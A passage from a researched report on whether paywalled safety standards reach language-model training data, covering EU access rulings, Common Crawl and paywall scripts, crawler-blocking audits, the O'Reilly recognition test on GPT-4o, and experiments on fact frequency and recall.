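The text of the standards is still not on the open web. A company that trains language models could request standards one by one, but the regulation lets the Commission negotiate over very large requests, and the company would still need a legal basis for copying the text into its training data. A 2019 EU directive might provide one, because it allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, known as text and data mining. Copyright owners can opt out of this exception, except where research organisations use it for science, and standards bodies that sell AI licences have a strong incentive to opt out. A retrieval tool would also need a legal basis, because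 it would have to store the standard and show parts of it to users. An engineer can check a chatbot's answer against the official clause for free, but the chatbot may not have access to that clause.

### ISO, IEC and the cigarette case

Many European standards, such as the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1, are ISO or IEC documents with a European number. ISO and the IEC hold the copyright and sell these documents worldwide, so a free copy in Europe could cost them sales in Japan or Brazil. If they stopped letting CEN and CENELEC adopt their documents, European manufacturers might have to meet one standard at home and another abroad.

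In December 2024 ISO and the IEC sued the Commission over its handling of requests for access. They allege that it failed to consult them, to consider whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards as well as harmonised ones, and to consider whether disclosure would damage international relations (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The case still appears to be pending.

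A ruling on cigarettes has since weakened the second complaint. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to use another method, because the ISO method doesn't adequately account for smokers covering part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. A court in Rotterdam agreed and held that the ISO standards, which the EU had never published, didn't bind the foundation.

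On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice held that people must have free access to these ISO standards so that they can check whether cigarettes comply. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) defines this access as "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". But the foundation lost on its main point, because the Court held that a party that had already seen the official text couldn't insist on a different method merely because the Official Journal had never printed the standards.

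Both sides can use this judgment. CEN and CENELEC take it as approval of their current approach and argue, IBF Solutions reports, that the EU has no immediate duty to publish the cited standards. Their view has some support, because the Court enforced unpublished standards against someone who had read them. But it's harder to call access "general" if each reader has to apply for it. The Commission official in charge of standards policy read the judgment more broadly, saying that standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to the notes of a March 2026 hearing by the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an EU advisory body.

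### Who should pay

The standards bodies' main objection is financial. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) describes copyright as essential to the system's "financial sustainability", because the national bodies that sell the standards also organise much of the work. The lawyers for Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know also expected the 2024 ruling to have large consequences, claiming in a press release quoted by Euronews that it would require a "full reset" of European standardisation.

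The Court partly answered this objection in the cigarette case. It said that if the EU makes an international standard binding to protect something like human health, the EU must pay for free access to it, particularly where the standard is under copyright. Writing for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the 2012 regulation on standards already provides a legal basis for financing the work. This answers the objection only if the EU pays enough to replace lost sales, and the Court set no amount.

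Standards bodies may lose only a modest amount of revenue as long as the free version is view-only. A manufacturer with several engineers will probably still buy a copy that they can search, print and annotate. But the restrictions that protect those sales also keep the text away from AI tools. If the EU published plain, downloadable text, both people and AI tools could use it more easily, but the standards bodies would probably lose much more revenue.

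### The new standards regulation

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012, mainly to speed up standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the average time to write a standard would fall from six years to four. The proposal would also codify the Court's rulings on access. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), "dedicated repositories" would give free access to standards developed under EU law.

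A repository would help human readers, who could look up a standard without waiting for an official to answer. Its value for AI depends on whether it publishes the standards as ordinary web pages or in a view-only reader behind a login. Either way, the copyright question would remain unless the new law settled it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, still have to agree on the law's text and can change it.

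### Standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, depends on harmonised standards too. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to allow effective human oversight. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that developers will use to learn what these requirements mean in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has dealt with a complaint about this process, including its transparency and the kinds of experts on the committee.

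The standards are late; the Commission originally wanted them by the end of April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

Each national standards body sets its own price for harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the 2024 ruling should let people read it for free on request. Before that, the argument for free access is weaker, since a standard gets its legal effect from the citation. A company that wants to prepare early may therefore have to buy a standard that later becomes free to read.

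Many language models that answer questions about the AI Act finished training before these standards were final, so they could have learned about the standards only from drafts and commentary. If such a model describes a requirement that the committee later dropped, the error comes from the date of its training data. A free repository would correct the error only if the model could look up the final text.

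## Whether paywalled text reaches training data: Common Crawl and the O'Reilly books

The courts in Philadelphia and Luxembourg made some standards free for people to read, but a language model's training data depends on what crawlers can collect. Under the paywall hypothesis, access barriers keep the primary text out of that data. Newspaper paywalls often fail to keep text from crawlers because the website sends the article before hiding it. Shops that sell standards don't send the text until someone pays, so a crawler is much less likely to get it there. The text can still leak by other routes, and a test on computer books suggests that at least one OpenAI model learned from pages that were for sale.

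### How a crawler gets past a paywall

A crawler works through a list of web addresses. It requests the page at each address, and the server, the computer that hosts the website, sends back a file. The crawler saves the file and adds any links in it to the list. A browser makes the same kind of request but also runs the scripts in the file, which are small programs that can load more text or cover the page with a request to subscribe.

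Many newspapers' servers send the whole article to everyone, then rely on a script to check whether the reader has a subscription and hide the text if not. A crawler that doesn't run the script keeps the whole article. The blog post *A Profile of Common Crawl* explains that publishers do this partly so that search engines can index the full text, and that they could build a stricter paywall. With a stricter paywall, the server checks for a subscription first and sends non-subscribers only the opening lines.

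A crawler that ignores scripts can also miss free text. On some websites, the server sends a nearly empty page and a script then loads the text in the reader's browser, so the crawler saves only the nearly empty page. Whether a crawler can capture a free, view-only page of a building code may therefore depend on how the publisher programmed it.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, keeps the largest public archive of web pages. Its crawler, CCBot, adds between one and four billion pages every few weeks. OpenAI used the archive to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Google and others have filtered it into smaller training sets. One kind of filter keeps only pages that resemble a sample of good writing. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, developers have chosen the sample by counting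 upvotes on sites like Reddit. Such a filter could favour a popular forum answer about stair heights over the building code section it paraphrases.

On 4 November 2025, The Atlantic published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who had searched Common Crawl's archive for articles from paywalled publications. Reisner estimated that it held millions of them, from The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and others. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, got the articles without logging in because it never ran the paywall script that hides them.

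Reisner also doubted that Common Crawl deletes articles when publishers ask. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarises the evidence. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, that about half of its members' content had been removed. But Common Crawl's file records showed no change to any content file since 2016. The search tool on its website also returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles.

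Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that it had lied to publishers and writing, "We do not scrape paywalled material." Skrenta explained that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visits only public pages and obeys websites' instructions to crawlers. Editing the archive's files would break them, so when a publisher requests removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its search tools.

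The two accounts disagree less than their tone suggests. Both describe a crawler that requests public addresses without logging in, and Skrenta's reply didn't mention the script. If a server sends the whole article to anyone who asks, whether the article is "paywalled" is partly a matter of definition. Both also imply that old pages stay in the archive, so it's unclear what the lawyer's "half" referred to. Skrenta gave Reisner no answer about where such percentages came from.

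The publishers have not accepted the reply. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, an American trade body, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and remove the ones it has (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

For safety standards, the permanence of Common Crawl's archive may matter more than how CCBot gets past paywall scripts. If CCBot ever saved a standard from an open page, such as one of Public.Resource.Org's, the copy is probably still in the archive, even if the page is gone.

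File size is another obstacle. According to a note beneath Skrenta's post, the archive truncated files at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has truncated them at 5 mebibytes since then. Ordinary web pages are rarely that long, but scanned standards easily can be. PDFs also normally store the index to their contents at the end, so software may be unable to read a truncated one.

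### What a standards shop sends

A crawler can collect very little from a standards shop. An entry in the online shop's *Product List* from CSA Group, the Canadian standards body, consists of a title, the languages, the year, the publisher and a link marked "Purchase". The server sends the document only to buyers, so there is no hidden text for a crawler to collect. University subscriptions restrict access in a similar way. Stanford Libraries' *Standards, codes, methods, and protocols* directs students to a large collection from ISO, the IEC and other bodies that only Stanford users can open.

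ISO tries to discourage buyers from passing on their copies. It watermarks each electronic copy with details including the buyer's email address, and its terms let it charge three times the licence fee for each unauthorised disclosure. It has also formally opted out of the European exception for text and data mining. Someone who finds a copy elsewhere never agreed to ISO's terms, but copyright law still applies to them.

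Shops that sell standards do put some of the text online as a preview. *Functional safety and AI systems* is a 73-page report about using AI in equipment that has to fail safely. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), includes a sample with the table of contents, introduction, scope and definitions. A model could learn from a sample like this that the report discusses "detection mechanisms for switching" on page 30, but not what those mechanisms are.

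Many of the preview's definitions come from IEC 61508-4, which the IEC also sells and which is part of the main standard on the safety of electronic control systems. The preview reproduces them with their clause numbers, including the definition of "safety" as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A model that can reproduce this definition may not have been trained on IEC 61508-4 itself. Questions about a standard's scope and definitions are therefore a poor test of whether a model was trained on the full text.

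The same catalogue page also has a summary above the sample, with a section headed "Key topics and technical requirements", and lower down the page calls the document a standard. But it is actually a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information and sets no requirements. This small error is the kind that the third link of the hypothesis describes, and it is on a page that any crawler can read.

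### Asking crawlers to stay away

Where a server does send the text, the website's owner can still ask crawlers not to take it, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists crawlers and the pages they should skip. The convention dates from 1994. It has no legal force of its own and works only if the crawler's operator obeys it.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how many websites had begun to object to AI crawlers. They did the work as part of the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that studies where training data comes from. They examined about 14,000 of the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training sets built from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and another 10,000 were a random sample of sites that appear in all three sets. For each site, they looked up old versions of the robots.txt file and the terms of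 use, month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

By April 2024, websites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied more than 5 percent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in C4, and at least 28 percent of those from its largest sources. Nearly all of these bans were less than a year old. The restricted share rose most among news sites, from 3 percent of their tokens to almost 45 percent. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4, but Longpre and colleagues report that most crawlers ignore such terms. Publishers such as the International Code Council, which bans AI use in its terms, may therefore get little protection from them.

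A ban doesn't remove text that a training set already contains. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, so it still includes text from a newspaper that began to block crawlers in 2023. Bans could affect later training sets more. If crawlers obey them, Longpre and colleagues expect the mix of text to shift away from news and forums towards the websites of organisations and online shops. Manufacturers publish their guides on such sites, so vendor commentary might make up more of the training text about safety rules. The audit doesn't test this, because it sorted websites into types such as news, government and e-commerce, with no type for standards publishers.

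Later audits show more blocking, but they count websites instead of tokens, so the percentages aren't comparable. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites in August and September 2025, of which 10.6 percent completely blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5 percent blocked CCBot. The rate is higher among the top thousand sites, where over 35 percent blocked GPTBot, up from 5 percent in August 2023, according to PPC Land.

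Fewer sites block the crawlers that fetch a page when a user asks a question, and only 6.5 percent barred OpenAI's. A chatbot may therefore be able to look up a page that its developer couldn't use for training. This makes the fifth link of the hypothesis, that retrieval meets the same barrier, a little less likely for free pages.

Blocking also depends on crawlers following a site's instructions. Kim and colleagues found that crawlers follow strict instructions less often than lenient ones, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shopping software. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites and handles much of their traffic, found the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had barred its crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Perplexity did this by using crawlers that didn't identify themselves and by switching networks.

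In July 2025 Cloudflare began letting website owners choose, for each AI crawler, whether to let it in for free, charge it or block it. *terms.txt* proposes a common format for sites to state their conditions and prices. Neither scheme would currently help much with standards, because a standards body would first have to put the full text on a web page. Bodies like ISO prefer to sell AI licences directly.

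### The O'Reilly test

Even a strict paywall doesn't guarantee that a book stays out of training data. O'Reilly Media, which publishes books for programmers, shows the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four for free, and sells access to the rest. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used this division to test whether OpenAI's models had learned from the paid part, for which OpenAI had no licence. Co-author Tim O'Reilly runs the publishing company, so he has an interest in the result.

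The researchers cut 34 books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of every passage. The researchers then showed the tested model all four versions and asked it to pick the one taken word for word from the book. Models tend to favour certain positions, such as the first option, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in all 24 orders. A passage's guess rate is the share of those 24 rounds in which the model chose the original, and random guessing would give 25 percent.

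A high rate of correct guesses proves little by itself, because a good model can often distinguish a person's writing from a machine's paraphrase. GPT-4o picked the original 78 percent of the time even in books that came out after its training data ended. On such books, GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, scored 57 percent, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31 percent. So the researchers compared each model's scores on books published before and after its training data ended. If a model had trained on the earlier books, it should score higher on those.

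They measured the difference with a score called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To see what it means, take one book from before the cutoff date and one from after it, and check which has the higher average guess rate. The AUROC is the share of all such pairs in which the earlier book wins. A model that recognised nothing would score about 0.5. For GPT-4o the researchers had 19 earlier books and 5 later ones, and it scored 0.82 on the paywalled passages:

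pairs won by the earlier book = 0.82 × 19 × 5 ≈ 78 of 95

GPT-4o scored 0.82. On the same kind of text, GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54, both close to chance. GPT-4o's score does not mean that 82 percent of the books were in its training data or that it identified 82 percent of the passages correctly.

With only five later books, the estimate for GPT-4o is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.60, a slight difference between earlier and later books, to 0.96, an almost perfect one. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the score of 0.82. When the researchers shuffled the labels "earlier" and "later" among the books 5,000 times, only 1.4 percent of the shuffles gave a score that high. Leaving out any one book kept the score between 0.79 and 0.87.

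Changes in the style of programming books over the years could also mislead the test, because a model might do better on older books without having been trained on them. GPT-4o Mini scored near chance even though its training data ended in the same month as GPT-4o's, which counts against this explanation, though a smaller model may memorize less. The researchers also tried false cutoff dates. Dates before the real cutoff separated the books less well, as expected, but some later dates separated them better than the real one did.

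Because of this odd result, they checked the later books again. O'Reilly had put draft chapters of two of the five on its platform before GPT-4o's cutoff, so the model may have seen them. If it had, the true score should be higher. Leaving out one of these two books raised the combined score for free and paywalled passages from 0.79 to 0.86, but left only four later books.

GPT-4o's lower score of 0.64 on the free passages is not reliable evidence that it had learned the paid text better, because most of the free text comes from chapter openings, which are written differently. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paid passage after it, the scores were 0.80 and 0.74, too close to show a clear difference. This is roughly what one would expect if whole copies of the books had entered the training data, since a complete copy includes both the free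 and the paid text.

The test can't show where such copies came from. Library Genesis (LibGen), a large collection of pirated books, had all the titles the researchers tested. The text could also have come from quotations on websites or passages that users pasted into chatbots. Rosenblat and colleagues reported "strong recognition" of paywalled content in their first abstract but called the results preliminary in the revised one. The revised wording fits the evidence better. GPT-4o probably trained on at least some of the paid text, but the test doesn't show that OpenAI got past O'Reilly's own paywall.

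The same test would be harder to run on standards. ISO's terms forbid buyers from using a standard to evaluate language models, so a researcher would need ISO's permission. New editions also repeat much of the old text, which makes it hard to find a standard that a model can't have seen. Standards have such a distinctive style that a model might pick out the original wording almost every time without having read it. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that the method could stop working on single passages once a model guesses correctly more than 96 percent of the time on unseen text. OpenAI's newer models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they may be close to that limit even on ordinary books.

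### Leaked and reposted copies

Pirate libraries hold standards as well as books. Anna's Archive, which collects and indexes the contents of several of them, lists "standard documents" among the collections it manages with one branch of LibGen. A developer that trained on a whole pirate library could have included standards without looking for them. The watermark wouldn't prevent this, though ISO might be able to use it to identify who leaked the file. People also upload documents to file-sharing websites, but there seems to be no good evidence of how many standards end up there or whether crawlers can open them.

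Governments and industry bodies put some technical text online themselves, as Boise did with its stair rules. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a set of questions about seven industries including chemicals, rail transport and electric power, took its standards from documents that government agencies and industry associations had published. It treated tables as noise, along with advertisements and garbled characters. A training set that did the same would lose tables like the ASTM table of minimum wall thicknesses, even if it kept every sentence around them.

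These open copies cover only a small part of what publishers sell. American fair-use rulings have so far let websites post fewer than 200 standards. ASTM alone has over 12,000, according to *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (2025), and the American Petroleum Institute has more than 1,100 standards and other documents for the oil and gas industry. People are more likely to repost a rule that a law cites or that many builders need. The primary text is therefore most likely to be missing for specialised standards that no law mentions.

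### A count that nobody has made

Nobody appears to have published a count of the standards text in C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma or any other open training set. The first link of the hypothesis therefore rests on how the shops work, which is good evidence about one route into the data but no evidence about the others.

Researchers could make such a count, because anyone can download and search these sets. Searching for ISO's "All rights reserved" footer would produce far too many hits, because it also appears on the pages of the free previews. Sentences from the main clauses would work better, as long as no preview includes them. Researchers would also need a count for a free rule to compare with. A few hits wouldn't show that a model can recall the text, since recall depends partly on how often the text appears.

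This would be harder to do for the leading chatbots, whose developers keep their training data secret. Newspapers have made more progress by suing. A court document unsealed in September 2026 alleges that OpenAI took more than 10 million articles, almost a third of them from the New York Times, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's fair-use defence in early November.

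The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, OpenAI could probably search for the text of ISO 13849-1 too.

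## How often a fact appears and whether a model recalls it: the NanoKnow experiment

A model trained on the text of a standard may still be unable to answer questions about it, partly because recall depends on how often a fact appeared in its training data. Commentary could therefore matter a great deal, because a rule may appear once in its official document and a hundred times on other websites. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured the effect of frequency on recall in models whose training data anyone can search.

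### Counting answers in public training data

Gu and colleagues tested eight versions of nanochat, a family of language models that learned their facts from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of about 97 million educational web pages. The versions have between 561 million and 2.2 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots.

The questions came from two older collections: Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, a search program fetched the 100 web pages that best matched it. The researchers kept the pages that contained the exact answer, then had another language model read the surrounding text and discard pages where the answer appeared only by coincidence. For example, a page about a basketball team's loss to South Carolina doesn't answer a question about who won a championship, even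 if the answer is South Carolina. They called a question "supported" if at least one page remained. About 66 percent of the Natural Questions items and 71 percent of the SQuAD items were supported.

NanoKnow checked the split by giving the unsupported questions to a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The model answered 0.8 percent correctly from memory in one collection and 1.5 percent in the other. A small model almost never correctly guesses a specific fact that its training data doesn't contain, and the same is presumably true of a clause when neither the clause nor any commentary on it is in the data.

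Gu and colleagues then grouped the supported questions by how many pages gave the answer: 1 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 50, or more than 50. Answering from memory, the larger models were more than twice as accurate in the over-50 group as in the 1-to-5 group. The smallest models showed no such pattern and got almost everything wrong, probably because they have too little room to store facts.

The count includes only pages that give the right answer, so the experiment shows that repetition helps recall but not what happens when pages disagree. Common facts may also be easier to learn for reasons other than repetition.

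Frequency matters in much larger models too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Together, P and S explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. Because of the logarithm, each further gain requires multiplying the number of works on a topic, and a tenfold increase raised the score by only about 0.08.

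### What happens when the model gets the text

Gu and colleagues also gave the models text along with the question, as a retrieval tool would. The table shows results for one model with 1.9 billion parameters on supported questions. Another language model judged the answers. In the last two rows, the useful passage came first, followed by the irrelevant ones and then the question.

| What the model received | Natural Questions, % correct | SQuAD, % correct |
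|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.6 | 16.9 |
| One irrelevant passage | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Passage containing the answer | 49.2 | 55.1 |
| The same, plus one irrelevant passage | 44.7 | 47.8 |
| The same, plus four irrelevant passages | 37.8 | 36.7 |

Giving the model the right passage more than doubled accuracy and reduced the effect of frequency, but didn't remove it. An irrelevant passage on its own led to lower accuracy than no passage at all, and each irrelevant passage added to a useful one lowered accuracy further. The search program had ranked these irrelevant passages highly, so they looked related to the question. Similarly, a search for a rule on stairs could easily return the section on ramps.

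With a passage in hand, models still did better on questions whose answers were in their training data. On SQuAD, again with a 1.9-billion-parameter model but counting only exact matches, the scores were 67.2 percent for supported questions and 55.4 percent for unsupported ones. It is tempting to conclude that evidence helps most when the model has already seen the answer, but the improvements were almost equal:

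supported: 67.2 − 11.4 = 55.8 points

unsupported: 55.4 − 1.5 = 53.9 points

The unsupported questions may also be harder. For standards this is fairly good news, because it suggests that retrieval could help about as much with a rule the model has never seen as with a familiar one, if the tool can get the text.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicts what they have memorised. The memorised answer tended to appear more often with larger models and with questions about more common subjects, though model families differed a lot. A model could therefore repeat an error found on many websites even when the prompt contains the official clause. Models can also apply new text incompletely. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated medical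 guidance. The strongest model's rate of recognising that the advice had changed was 20 percentage points higher than its rate of applying the change in full.

### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer from memory may not mean the model never learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the largest models have stored almost all the facts they were tested on but often fail to recall them. In their example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

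The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four ordinary questions without the passage, two in each direction. It had eight tries at each question and had to be right in more than half of them.

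GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they couldn't directly recall 26 to 34 percent. The gap between storage and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63 percent of the rare ones and 85 percent of the popular ones.

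When models built to reason before answering did so, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't directly recall, and at most about 20 percent of those they hadn't stored. This is good evidence that failing to store a fact is different from failing to recall it, although finishing a passage is an indirect test of storage and a model may sometimes guess correctly from the context.

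The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Small models can store fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to store 85 percent of the facts tested, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. Frequency may determine which facts a small model stores and which ones a large model can recall. But even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is free and belongs to a website that developers value highly, so a paid standard could be much rarer in training data than anything Calderon and colleagues tested.

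An earlier experiment shows that a model can memorise a text without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for 100,000 people and trained small models on them. Models trained on a single version of each biography could recite the text, but even after further training on questions about half the people, they could answer almost no questions about the other half. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data contained several rewordings of each biography.

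### One closed document and a hundred summaries

Suppose a rule appears in one paywalled standard and a hundred free summaries. If the standard was not in the training data, both accounts predict that the model will learn whatever the summaries contain. It probably won't recall a clause that all the summaries omit, and reasoning for longer will rarely help.

The two accounts predict different results if one copy of the standard did get into the training data. On the frequency account, that copy is one page among 101 and should hardly change the answer. On the storage account, a large model may have stored the official wording even if it answers an ordinary question with the summaries' version. A researcher could test this by giving the model the clauses that come just before the rule, or by letting it reason. If the model then produces the official wording, it had stored it.

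This goes beyond what either experiment tested, because neither included facts with rival versions. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) covers such competition and reports that the error rate rises steadily with the logarithm of how many times more common the dominant knowledge is than the knowledge it displaces.

Allen-Zhu and Li's result also means that a hundred summaries that reword a rule accurately might teach it to a model better than the standard itself would. The paywall hypothesis therefore holds only if the summaries are wrong in the same way.

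### Journal articles and retractions

Academic articles offer a rough comparison because the text of each one appears in few places, while other people cite and discuss it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess the journal, the year and the first author's institution. Most answers were wrong. The model named the correct journal for 2.7 percent of uncited articles and 32.6 percent of the most cited ones. For the larger GPT-4.1, the figures were 6.4 and 56.8 percent.

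Citations therefore helped, but not reliably. Among articles in the *Chemical Engineering Journal*, guesses were worse for the more cited ones. The information that citations repeat also seems to matter. A reference list gives the journal's name but not the author's institution, and GPT-4o mini got the institution right for only 13.6 percent of the most cited articles. Commentary on standards may similarly repeat the main number and leave out the exception.

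In the later study *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 retracted articles. All had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models still answered that the article had not been retracted in 82, 84 and 88 percent of cases. They wrongly called an article retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 answers on full articles.

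The models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. They may have relied only on that text and not on their training, so a different question might have got better results. The three models also tended to recognise the same retractions, which suggests that all three had some of the same retraction news in their training data.

When a paper is retracted or a standard is replaced, the old text stays online, and the notice that it no longer holds is usually somewhere else. But a new edition of a standard restates the rule and attracts its own commentary, while a retraction only withdraws a claim. An old edition may also still be the law, as in Philadelphia. Thelwall's result makes it plausible that models miss when a standard has been replaced, but it can't show how often they do.

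### Three pages against seventeen

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a standard once required a guard rail at least 900 mm high and that the new edition requires 1,000 mm. The training data contains 20 pages on the subject. Three give 1,000 mm and 17 still give 900 mm, with nothing to show which edition they mean. If the model simply reproduces these frequencies, then:

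probability of 1,000 mm = 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15

A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong every time, not 85 percent of the time. Adding one copy of the official text raises the probability of the correct height only to 4 ÷ 21, or about 0.19. The developer would have to include 15 copies, or give one copy the weight of 15, to put the correct height ahead, 18 to 17.

The result depends on the 17 pages giving the same wrong height. A superseded edition is dangerous because it leads pages to repeat the same error. If the pages gave 17 different wrong heights, each would have a probability of only 0.05, and the correct height would be the most likely answer even though most pages were wrong.

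Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a similar pattern in tiny models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect mathematics. When a single false rule produced all the errors, and those errors made up 80 percent of the examples, the models preferred the false version in 90 percent of pairs. When correct and incorrect examples were equally common, the models had almost no preference. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which train on far more varied text and are trained further afterwards.

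The guard rail example goes further than NanoKnow's results support. NanoKnow's method would put the current rule in the rarest group and the old one in the next rarest, which predicts weaker recall of the current rule but not which rule a model would give. The source and date of each page could also affect the result.

Older material sometimes outnumbers newer material in training data. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the open training data of the model OLMo 2 for the titles of medical reviews and found that older reviews appeared more often. They also asked eight models 512 medical questions whose accepted verdict had changed, and 32 to 41 percent of the answers matched the old verdict. This is weak evidence of outdated memory, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would match the old one about a third of the time.

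*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of old and new versions, with 721 multiple-choice questions written from real changes between versions of medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent, which is evidence against a simple rule that models favor the older version. Some questions may be guessable, since even a model with 3 billion parameters chose the current answer 54 percent of the time. All the models did worse on newer guidelines, which Guan and colleagues suggest may appear less often in training data.

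When the question named the year of an older guideline, accuracy dropped to between a quarter and just over half of the accuracy for current guidelines. A builder whose city still enforces an old edition may therefore get the wrong rule from a model even after naming the edition.

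## Machinery safety standards sold by ISO and IEC

ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 are among the main standards for keeping people safe around machines, and all three are for sale. Catalogue previews show the opening pages, and Europeans can ask to read some standards of this kind for free, but few websites may lawfully post the rest. Much of whatever language models know about these standards probably comes from commentary. Commentary may have been enough for models to learn one famous chart in ISO 13849-1, which a small OpenAI model applied almost perfectly in a 2025 test without having it in the prompt.

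### The three standards

ISO 12100 gives a general method for assessing a machine's risks. The designer works out who will use the machine, where and for how long, then lists everything about it that could hurt someone. For each hazard, the designer estimates how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. If the risk is too high, the designer changes the machine or adds protection and repeats the steps. EU law requires manufacturers to assess risks this way before they put the CE mark on a machine.

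ISO 13849-1 grades a control system's safety functions, such as stopping a press when someone opens the guard, from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). At level e, the average probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in ten million per hour. The designer first determines the required performance level for the hazard, then must show that the finished system reaches it.

IEC 61508 is broader and applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, such as a controller that shuts off a furnace when the boiler pressure gets too high. Standards for particular industries build on it. IEC 61508 has its own scale of four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and its requirements cover a system from first concept to decommissioning.

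LLMpedia's article *IEC 61508*, which GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, gets this outline right. It lists the four levels and the stages of a system's life, but gives no failure rate for any level and almost no requirement that an engineer could check. Much of the article consists of names, including Shell, Airbus and the House of Lords. This may be partly because LLMpedia looks for new subjects among the names in existing articles. Still, the article is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on many pages that mention the standard and few that quote it.

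### The risk graph

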